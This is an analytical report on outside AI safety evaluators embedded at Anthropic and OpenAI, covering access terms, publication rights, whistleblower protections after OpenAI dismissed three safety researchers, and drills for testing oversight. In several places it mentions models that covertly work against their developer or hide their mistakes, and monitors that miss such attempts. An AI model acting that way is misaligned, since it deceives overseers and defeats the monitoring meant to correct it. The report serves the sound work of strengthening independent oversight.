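| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risk levels, incidents and safety practices | METR |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Unclear |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | The internal workings of models during training | Unclear |
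| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a study of its monitors is planned | METR |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Transluce, with computing power, equipment and workspace from OpenAI |

METR accepts no payment for assessing risk, according to METR, although developers give it access to models and free tokens to run them.

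The public terms are most detailed for METR's work at Anthropic and for Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk-assessment teams can use, with some exclusions | Code, data, training results and model versions relevant to four agreed claims | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
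| Employees | Anthropic encourages staff to treat the evaluators as colleagues | Only people OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names | One point of contact; no stated right to interviews |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Two reports with independent conclusions | Transluce controls its report, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance; METR can object publicly | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce can disclose any serious effect on its conclusions |
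| Attestation | No requirement reported | Required for what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI's general protocols cover it |
| Conflicts of interest | METR staff on other Anthropic projects can't see this team's work | OpenAI's general protocols cover disclosures and cooling-off periods | OpenAI screens and approves each evaluator |
| Disputes | METR can challenge redactions in public | OpenAI's general protocols cover them | The contact, then executives and the Safety and Security Committee |

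Unlike the other three, Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve training, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an outsider who wants to know whether OpenAI keeps its promises will probably learn more from the other three.

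### Which employee the access resembles

"Employee-like access" means little until an agreement specifies which employees it refers to, because access varies by role. A salesperson at an AI company can't open the training data, and a researcher may never see the company's legal advice. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the access of staff who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers.

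NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic gives METR's six evaluators company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same systems as its own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about revealing the architecture because METR's evaluators may also work for its competitors, but that it generally tries to share details after an internal review when the stakes justify it. Withholding the architecture could become a problem if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

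OpenAI gives its outside evaluators narrower access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims and particular models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but not because it would make the company look bad.

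Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, though he welcomes the pilots because nobody forced the company to run them. He is right so far, but OpenAI may still fulfil the promise. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

Broad access can also give evaluators more material than they can review. Security specialist Jacob Krell points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people with employee-level access get an employee's volume of documents. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up and to leave some things unreviewed. Apollo has the same number of people but only four claims to test, so it may examine each more thoroughly, but it could miss a danger that nobody thought to include in the claims. METR's assignment at OpenAI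 is a compromise, because OpenAI selects the training run and METR sets its own priorities within it.

### Who controls what the evaluators publish

A few days before Anthropic announced METR's access, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

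This conflict is hard to resolve by negotiation because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If a new training method makes a model learn to hack twice as fast, competitors would like to know what it is, but an outsider can't properly judge the evaluators' warning without knowing something about the method.

METR met this problem in a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR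 was able to add a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could be "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risk that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. He also wrote that the assessment was separate from Anthropic's embedded-evaluator commitment, so the assessment is only indirect evidence of how the October terms will work.

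The same day, METR published a partly unfavourable judgement under a similar redaction right. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's right to redact therefore didn't stop METR from disagreeing with it in public, though readers still have to take much of the evidence on trust.

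Trust in outside evaluators is harder to justify when there are no agreed standards for their work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control. An accountant can report that a company's books are in order because other accountants know what was checked, but an AI evaluator who reports only that the risk is low is asking people to accept the evaluator's judgement. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public.

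Anthropic has responded to the same uncertainty by introducing access in stages. In the first tier, evaluators do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. In the second, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is in the third, with employee-like access and publication rights similar to those in the second. SecureBio is in the first, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and publication rights afterwards. Although it is reasonable to start a new partner on a small task, SecureBio has a reason to avoid conflict with Anthropic, which both approves its report and decides whether to move it to a higher tier.

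Developers have reason to worry about leaks, even if the concern can also serve as an excuse. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models in March. In May, they had tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of METR's systems that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. Embedding can reduce this risk because evaluators can work on the developer's hardware without moving the data to their own systems. Charnock and colleagues add that people on site may come across secrets unrelated to their task, so a developer might supervise them or limit what they take away.

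Attestation also gives a company some control over what evaluators publish. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor failed for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof, such as a log. The rule protects OpenAI from a report based on one employee's mistake or office gossip. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

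After a reorganisation, the company may decline to attest to what an employee told an evaluator because nobody who remains knows whether it is true, much as EY feared at Twitter. An evaluator should therefore ask for an attestation soon after the conversation, while the employee is still there to confirm it.

### Whether the evaluators can afford to disagree

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The article quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

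The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has also questioned METR's independence. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Its critical review of the August risk report suggests that friendships haven't stopped it from disagreeing, although nobody can tell from one review whether METR would have been harsher without those friendships.

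Money is a more obvious problem for Faculty. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work directly, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI. On the day the partnership was announced, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess, and no payment that depends on their findings. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund. Until then, Faculty could reduce doubts about its independence by disclosing how much other business Accenture has with Anthropic.

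Goodfire could face a different conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an evaluator that might be bought by the developer it assesses should still disclose any such talks.

Gyges' point about revocable authority is the most relevant to reorganisations, because a new executive may not value an arrangement a predecessor made. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A US statute provides for bank examinations, so a bank can't end them by changing its management. METR and the other evaluators can rely only on their agreements and on the embarrassment a developer would suffer if it broke one.

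### Terms that should outlast a reorganisation

Five terms would make a reorganisation less likely to end an assessment by accident. Each appears in part in at least one public agreement or proposal.

| Term | What to put in the agreement | Closest public match |
|---|---|---|
| Access tied to a task | Access lasts until the evaluators finish the agreed assessment, whoever manages the team | Apollo's four claims; METR's selected training run at OpenAI |
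| Several counterparts | At least two named employees, in different departments, who can arrange access and answer questions | Anthropic's encouragement to all staff to share information |
| Notice of changed reporting lines | The company tells the evaluators when a counterpart, an approver or the team under assessment gets a new manager | The proposal by Charnock and colleagues for targeted investigations after material changes |
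| A route to the board | Evaluators can take an unresolved dispute to named directors and get an answer by a deadline | Transluce's access to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
| The right to publish a loss of access | Evaluators can announce a serious loss when it happens, without approval | Transluce's right to report refused requests; Apollo's right to explain its limits |

An agreement that ties an evaluator's access to a task works best if it also lists the systems covered. METR's access at Anthropic is tied to that of the company's risk-assessment teams. If Anthropic moved those teams and reduced their access, METR's might shrink too, even if nobody had decided to restrict it. The agreement could set the teams' access on the day of signing as METR's minimum. Apollo has the opposite problem, because its access is limited to particular models. If OpenAI replaced one of them with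 a successor halfway through the four months, Apollo would need a right to continue the same test on the new model.

Transluce has to take a dispute about access first to its point of contact, who may also be the person who refused. The agreement doesn't name a substitute, so Transluce could be left without a contact if that person leaves. OpenAI has already dismissed the employee who served as its contact for METR. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint dedicated liaisons to coordinate an assessment. The liaisons should have different managers, as should the holders of a decision right.

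Transluce's published terms don't require notice of a changed reporting line, and NDTV's account of METR's terms at Anthropic doesn't mention such a requirement. A developer that wants to keep a reorganisation confidential until it is announced, especially before selling shares to the public, could send the notice on the day it tells its own staff. The notice should specify who now approves access and redactions, and whether that person is responsible for the model under assessment. It doesn't need to list every new manager in the company.

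Transluce has the clearest route to a board. If its contact and OpenAI's executives don't resolve a dispute, it can go directly to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, including results on internal models that Transluce can't publish, so its members could act on evidence the public never sees. But the arrangement sets no deadline for a response. If the committee took three weeks to answer a question about access, half of Transluce's pilot would be over.

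METR's reported remedy at Anthropic is to object in public. Charnock and colleagues suggest taking serious concerns there to the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If METR lost access to a database, the trustees couldn't restore that access themselves, but they could ask the directors why it had been lost.

Most of the evaluators with detailed public terms can already disclose limits on their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot. METR has said its report on Anthropic will describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work. These disclosures will presumably come with the reports, which may appear months after a company cuts off an evaluator's access. A right to publish a short notice immediately would let the public react while the company can still restore access.

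Companies can fairly object to immediate notices, because a technical fault or a slow reply could become a news story. The agreement can limit notices to losses of access that have lasted five working days and that prevent the evaluators from doing an agreed task. The agreement should also cover ending the whole assessment. The company might keep the right to end it early, but would have to give notice and let the evaluators publish what they had found.

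Goodfire and Faculty may need fewer of these terms for some of their work. A developer that hires specialists to debug a training run can end the work when it no longer wants the help, but it shouldn't cite such a project as independent oversight.

### When the only counterpart leaves in week six

Suppose four outside evaluators have 16 weeks inside a developer to find out whether its monitors would catch a model that hides its mistakes. The company gives them one contact, an alignment researcher who approves their data requests, arranges interviews and explains which records they can trust. In week four she mentions that one monitor was switched off for nine days during a training run. At the end of week six she resigns, and the company closes her accounts the same afternoon.

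Under an agreement without the five terms, the evaluators email her manager, who has just moved to another department. The company takes two weeks to find a successor, and he needs another two to learn the job. During these four weeks the evaluators can test models they already have but can't get new data or interviews, so they work at about half their normal speed. They lose eight of their remaining 40 person-weeks of work.

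The evaluators also lose the finding about the monitor, because they had planned to request all their attestations near the end. By week 15 nobody at the company remembers the nine days, and there is no time left to search the logs. The successor won't confirm something he never saw, so the evaluators can write that the company declined an attestation, but not what it was about.

Now suppose the agreement includes the five terms and requires the company to answer each request for an attestation within five working days. The evaluators submit the claim about the monitor in week four. By the end of week five, the company has either confirmed the claim or refused to, and the evaluators still have eleven weeks to look for proof.

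When the first counterpart resigns, a second counterpart in the security department takes over the next morning. The evaluators' accounts stay open because the company approved them for the whole assessment. Each evaluator loses about two days while the new counterpart works through the pending requests, for a total of 1.6 person-weeks.

The company also tells the evaluators that the monitoring team now reports to the executive in charge of the training run they are assessing. He would normally review their redactions, so they ask for another reviewer, and the company assigns its general counsel.

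The new manager of the monitoring team refuses to release a set of logs because his staff are busy with a launch. Under the agreement, the evaluators wait five working days and then write to the board committee, which has another five to answer. The committee tells the company to provide the logs, and they arrive at the end of week nine. The company adds two weeks to the part of the assessment that depends on them. If the committee hadn't answered, the evaluators could have published two sentences stating which task they could no longer complete and since when, without revealing anything in the logs.

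Some knowledge is lost when the second counterpart takes over. The first counterpart knew which alarms her colleagues routinely ignored, but she had mentioned only some of them. If the second has joined the weekly meetings from the start, she will know part of this, and the evaluators' notes may contain more. The evaluators may still need to repeat a few interviews.

If the second counterpart spends three hours a week on the assessment, the company pays for 48 hours of her time over 16 weeks. Her help, together with the standing access, saves the evaluators 6.4 weeks of one person's work, or about 256 hours. The evaluators get most of the benefit, but her hours come from a security department with its own deadlines. Her manager will be tempted to cancel the meetings as long as the first counterpart seems settled, so the agreement should require both counterparts to attend and give the company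 a week to replace either one who leaves.

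## Protecting staff who raise concerns or deal with outside evaluators

Outside evaluators depend on employees who are willing to tell them things, for example that a monitor was off for nine days. If the company objects to such a conversation, the employee risks more than the evaluators do, because she may lose her job while they may lose an assessment.

A reorganisation makes this risk worse because the company can abolish the post of an employee who has complained and give a plausible business reason, such as an overlap with another job. She may never find out whether her complaint influenced the decision. The manager who knew about it, and who told her she could discuss failed tests with an evaluator, may have left, and his successor knows only that she has been sending results to an outsider. Colleagues who keep their jobs may stop talking because they can't tell which of the old permissions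 still apply.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around 1 October 2026, accusing them of misconduct. It did not present the dismissals as part of a reorganisation, but they came less than three months after it changed its safety teams in July. Much of the dispute is about which conversations with outsiders the company had allowed.

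Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, as Forlini reported. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that developers should preserve their ability to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. The co-authors included Wang and senior people from OpenAI and its main competitors.

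In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. According to The Wall Street Journal, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt these designs. Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

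Greenblatt was also helping METR read the logs from the Hugging Face incident, so he was both campaigning on model design and taking part in an investigation OpenAI had agreed to. Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Inside the company, Korbak argued that METR would get too little access. Mia Glaese, who ran both research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

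On 1 September, The Information published a story about a technique in Astra that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The security staff found that some of the chats with Greenblatt were set to delete automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

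The Indian Express (2026) reproduces OpenAI's statement of 9 October and posts by Korbak and Wang. The table compares the two sides on the main points.

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why did they lose their jobs? | Korbak believes it was for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents | They broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information" |
| Did safety concerns play a part? | Balesni calls the stated reasons a pretext | No; the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns |
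| Did they leak secrets? | All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company | It found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter covered, but gave no details |
| Was Signal allowed? | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice | Signal was not approved, but its use was not the only reason |
| Why did Wang have access to an executive's email? | OpenAI gave it to her for recruiting and did not act when she asked to have it removed | It had no problem with the access itself |

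Wang says she opened one sensitive email by mistake and told the executive at once. OpenAI's answer about her access rules out the only reason she says she was given and contains no other.

The company's statements about METR are also hard to reconcile. Korbak says a manager told him, without giving details, that he was losing his job over how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI did not connect his dismissal to METR when it answered Fortune's questions. But KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR the mishandling of information went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that the work with the group was at least part of the complaint.

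The three published an open letter on 8 October. Financial Express reported that it was addressed to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to let its researchers talk openly with others in the field. They also wanted written rules for working with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", as Mowshowitz quotes them. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

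Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers after an internal investigation, that Korbak's job included talking to METR, and that Signal and Wang's access to the inbox came up. Outsiders cannot check what information OpenAI believes the researchers mishandled, which policy covered it, or what the further breach was. The deleted messages make this harder for everyone because they may have contained nothing secret, but the researchers can no longer produce them to prove it. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

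Mowshowitz writes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but he accepts that OpenAI might have legal and practical reasons for keeping good evidence to itself. OpenAI's silence and the researchers' willingness to talk are therefore only weak evidence for the researchers' account. In an earlier, similar dispute, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

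Even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other staff from talking to third parties. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to do so. He has an interest in the matter and his evidence is second-hand. But the fear would be reasonable, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it.

### What has emerged since

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR, but METR was among the four evaluators OpenAI announced on 16 November. However, NPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research, another of the four, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That employee therefore can't tell Apollo something in confidence.

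Twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three people OpenAI had dismissed had shared and with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They requested a reply by 13 November. OpenAI is not known to have answered publicly.

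The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face incident, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August. If the account is right, the two employees reached people with authority, but their warning didn't change the tests.

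### Paul Moore and HBOS

At the British bank HBOS, a reorganisation did remove the person who had raised concerns. HBOS was the country's largest mortgage lender when it came close to collapse in 2008. Paul Moore had been its head of group regulatory risk, in charge of checking that it followed the regulator's rules. In evidence that the House of Commons Treasury Committee published in February 2009, he wrote that he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and its sales culture was out of balance with its controls.

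Moore lost his post around the end of 2004, when the chief executive, James Crosby, reorganised the risk department. The bank gave the new job of group risk director to someone who, according to Moore, had mainly managed sales and had never managed risk. Moore brought a claim for unfair dismissal and settled it on terms that included confidentiality.

HBOS denied that it had removed Moore for his warnings. In 2005 it commissioned an inquiry from the accounting firm KPMG, which did not uphold his allegations. HBOS shared the results with the regulator, the Financial Services Authority. Crosby relied on that inquiry when he resigned as the regulator's deputy chairman in February 2009. Moore objected that KPMG was not independent because it was also the bank's auditor.

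Other official records support part of Moore's criticism. The regulator's December 2004 assessment found that the bank's risk staff still needed more influence over the business. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, in *An accident waiting to happen*, called the risk function "a cardinal area of weakness". The Commission found that risk staff had low status and that successive group risk directors lacked experience in the field.

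None of this establishes why Moore lost his job. The losses that ruined HBOS came mostly from corporate and foreign lending, while his warnings were largely about sales. But the bank could have explained his departure far more convincingly if someone with no business ties to it had examined the reorganisation before it took effect. KPMG began its review after Moore had gone, when a finding in his favour would have embarrassed the chief executive and the board.

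OpenAI has not announced an independent review of its October dismissals. An AI developer could commission an outside review, as HBOS did, but should choose the reviewers differently and bring them in earlier.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Korbak and Balesni probably qualified, and Wang may have, depending on her duties. A developer may not punish these employees for telling certain people about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger or breach exists, but doesn't have to be right. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single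 incident.

Large developers must also run an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report. At least once a quarter, they must also pass the reports to their officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused in the report.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former employees as well as staff. Companies with at least 50 workers need an internal channel, which must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally respond in substance within three months. People can also report directly to the authorities. The directive protects disclosures to the public only in limited cases, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. It may be of little use to someone employed in San Francisco, because EU countries apply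 it through their own employment laws.

The US has no equivalent federal law. A bipartisan group of senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. Securities law covers some reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the agency about the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements, according to Press Herald's *senator joins growing calls for openai to prove its not silencing staff* (2024).

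These laws leave a gap for staff who deal with evaluators. For example, an engineer in California finds that a monitor missed 12 of a model's 40 attempts to hide its mistakes. Her company has hired an outside evaluator to assess that monitor, so she sends him the result.

| Whom she tells | SB 53 | EU rules, if they apply to her | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate | Protected if the result meets the test of danger or breach | Protected through the internal channel if she suspects a breach | Would protect her if the result shows a danger or violation that the bill covers |
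| The authorities | Protected on the same condition, for California's attorney general or a federal authority | Protected on the same condition | Would protect her on the same condition |
| The contracted evaluator | Not protected | Protected only if he also runs the company's reporting channel | Probably would not protect her |
| A journalist | Not protected | Protected only in the limited cases for public disclosure | Would not protect her |

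An outside evaluator isn't on SB 53's list of recipients because he works for neither the government nor, as an employee, the company. Many worrying results would also fall short of the law's danger requirement. A monitor that misses 30% of attempts has a serious flaw, but that may not be a "specific and substantial danger" while other safeguards still work. If the company later decides that an employee shared too much with the evaluator, her protection depends almost entirely on what the company allowed her to share.

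European companies can partly close the gap themselves, because the directive lets a third party run an internal reporting channel. A developer could have an evaluator run the channel for reports about the AI Act. But the evaluator would then have two jobs, and would need to tell employees at the start of a conversation whether they were making a report or answering a question.

SB 53 could still help someone in the position of the three researchers, because they had raised their concerns with executives as well as outsiders. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. OpenAI would have to produce in court some of the detail it has withheld from the public. None of the three is known to have sued.

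### Written permission to share

OpenAI has good reasons to guard its secrets. On 13 October the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer charged with hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* reports that, according to court filings, he had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' travel. A rule that let employees share anything they considered relevant to safety would be easy to abuse.

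The company can instead list categories of information before an assessment begins. Anthropic does roughly this for METR. A developer could use three levels.

| Information | Rule |
|---|---|
| Results, transcripts and monitor failures within the agreed assessment | Share without asking |
| Results on other models, and samples of training data | Ask the company's liaison; if there is no answer in two working days, the request goes to the general counsel |
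| Architecture, model weights, customer data and legal advice | Don't share; take a safety concern about them to the board committee |

The general counsel should sign the permission for the whole assessment, so that it doesn't lapse when a manager leaves. The company can narrow it later, in writing, but should not discipline anyone for what they shared under the earlier version. Balesni's colleagues say he checked in with his managers throughout. Signed permission would have protected him better than a manager's memory, and would also have given OpenAI clear terms to enforce.

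The categories can't resolve every conflict. Balesni was worried about architecture, which is what a company most wants to keep secret. An employee could tell the evaluator how a new design affects safety without explaining how it works, for example by saying that a monitor now catches 60% of planted deceptions, down from 90%. If the evaluator can't judge the danger without knowing the design, the committee could let one person read about it on the company's computers.

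### A record of what staff shared

Each exchange with an evaluator needs only one line in a log, giving the date, the people, the category and the title of any document. The log shouldn't contain the information itself, because that would make it a target for theft. An employee who talks with an evaluator over lunch can add the line that afternoon.

The company should ban disappearing messages for this work, but it must then offer an equally secure alternative, such as an encrypted service that keeps a copy under the general counsel's control. If Korbak's messages to Greenblatt had gone through such a service, a reviewer could have checked them against the permission he had been given in an afternoon. The company would also have had less reason to look at his personal phone.

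A log of this kind could make retaliation easier. A product manager could read it to find out who had told the evaluators about his model's failures. The general counsel's office should therefore keep it, the evaluator should hold a copy of the entries, and managers in research and product should see it only during a formal investigation. Some people still won't speak if anyone writes down their name, and they need the confidential channel instead.

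### Review before dismissal

Before dismissing an employee who has recently raised a safety concern or worked with evaluators, the company should have someone outside the employee's reporting line examine the case. When OpenAI dismissed Korbak, this would have ruled out Glaese and anyone who reports to her, because she and Korbak had disagreed about METR's access. It isn't known who decided to dismiss him.

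The reviewer should find out which rule the employee broke, whether it existed in writing at the time, and how the company treated others who did the same. The employee should receive the reasons in writing and be able to answer them. A lawyer chosen by the board's independent directors could conduct the review, as long as her firm doesn't depend on the company for other work.

If the company suspects an employee of leaking, it can suspend her access the same day, so that she isn't logged in during the review, keep paying her, and give the reviewer ten working days. The reviewer can read secret evidence on the company's premises and publish only whether it supported the dismissal. If OpenAI's evidence is as strong as it claims, such a statement would have helped it more than its own assurances did.

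The same review should cover abolished posts, because managers could otherwise avoid it by calling a dismissal a reorganisation. The reviewer compares the proposed cuts with a confidential list of people who have raised concerns, which the managers planning the cuts never see. In a department of 60 where six people have raised concerns, cutting six posts at random would affect at least three of those people only about 1% of the time. A result like that justifies asking for an explanation of each cut, but it doesn't prove retaliation, because the people who raised concerns may all work in a team that the company has good reason to close.

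Some employees may raise a concern because they expect to be dismissed. They gain little by this, since the review delays a justified dismissal by only two weeks. The larger problem is that managers may put off dealing with real misconduct by safety staff because the process is tiresome.

### A channel that survives a new manager

In 2024 OpenAI said it had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Reports to a hotline still need someone to follow them up after the first investigator changes jobs. Each report should have a number, a due date, and an owner and deputy in different departments. Before a reorganisation takes effect, the company should assign every open report to someone who will still be in post afterwards, and tell the people who made the reports. If a report concerns the executive who is about to take over the department, its owner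 must not work for that executive.

One independent director should receive the list of open reports directly. British regulators have required large banks to appoint such a person, called a "whistleblowers' champion", since 2016, as the parliamentary commission that investigated HBOS had recommended. The champion makes sure that the reporting system works but doesn't investigate each case. At an AI developer, the director would see if a warning about missing monitors had been open for two months while the tests it concerned continued.

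Staff also need a confidential way to give information to special inquiries. In March 2024 an outside investigation concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The Washington Post reported that the investigation had given employees no way to share information confidentially, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

The first report can usually leave out technical secrets. "Monitoring is off in the largest training run" is enough for a director to ask questions, and a cleared investigator can look up the rest. Protecting the employee's identity is harder, because perhaps only four people know that the monitoring is off. The investigator can make the source less obvious by requesting the monitoring records of several runs at once, as part of a routine check.

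## Testing whether oversight still works

After a reorganisation, a warning channel may still be on the company's website even though nobody reads the messages, or a deputy may hold a right that she has never used. A company can look for such failures by running five tests before the change and again 30 and 90 days after it. The first round provides a baseline, so that managers can tell new problems from old ones. The 30-day round should reveal unfilled posts and missed handovers. By 90 days, the people newly in post should have made enough real decisions to examine.

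| Test | Before the change | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the holder of each stop authority | Ask staff, and correct the list | Ask the same questions again | Include newcomers and night staff |
| Run a stop drill and time it | Drill the current holders | Drill the new holders | Drill the deputies |
| Follow warnings to a decision | Trace 20 from the last quarter | Trace every warning that was open on the day of the change | Trace 20 new ones |
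| Count launches with incomplete tests | Check the last ten approvals | Check every approval since the change | Compare with the baseline |
| Ask evaluators about pressure | Survey the whole team | Interview anyone who has left | Repeat the survey |

An internal auditor, or someone else outside research, product and safety, should run the tests and send the results to executives and the board committee at the same time. The sample sizes are guesses at what a busy company can manage.

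### Who can stop an activity, and how fast

To find out who holds each stop authority, the tester questions staff instead of reading the list. The tester separately asks five people who work on an activity who could stop it tonight, and whom they would call next if that person didn't answer. The tester then asks the people they named whether they would act without permission. The company fails the test if staff name different people, or if a holder thinks they need someone else's approval.

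A high overall score can hide a failure in one activity. Suppose the tester asks five people working on each of eight activities who can stop that activity, and 36 of the 40 answers are correct. If the four wrong answers are spread across four activities, a reminder may be enough. If they all concern hacking evaluations, four of the five people working on those evaluations don't know who can halt the work. Staff may also know the right name but doubt that the person would dare to halt an important run.

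In a stop drill, the tester sets off a realistic alarm on a real but inexpensive run, preferably at night. She records when someone responds, when someone decides, and when the last copy of the model stops. The company fails the drill if the decision takes longer than the company's own limit (30 minutes under OpenAI's August rule), if the responder waits for a manager's permission, or if a copy keeps running. A drill that idles 1,000 chips for two hours would cost $6,000 at $3 per chip-hour.

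Staff may do better in a drill than in a real incident because nobody objects when they stop a cheap run, and a planted alarm usually looks dangerous. Some drills should interrupt work that a product team is waiting for, and some should replay an ambiguous alarm from the past. The tester should also include harmless alarms, or responders will learn to stop every time.

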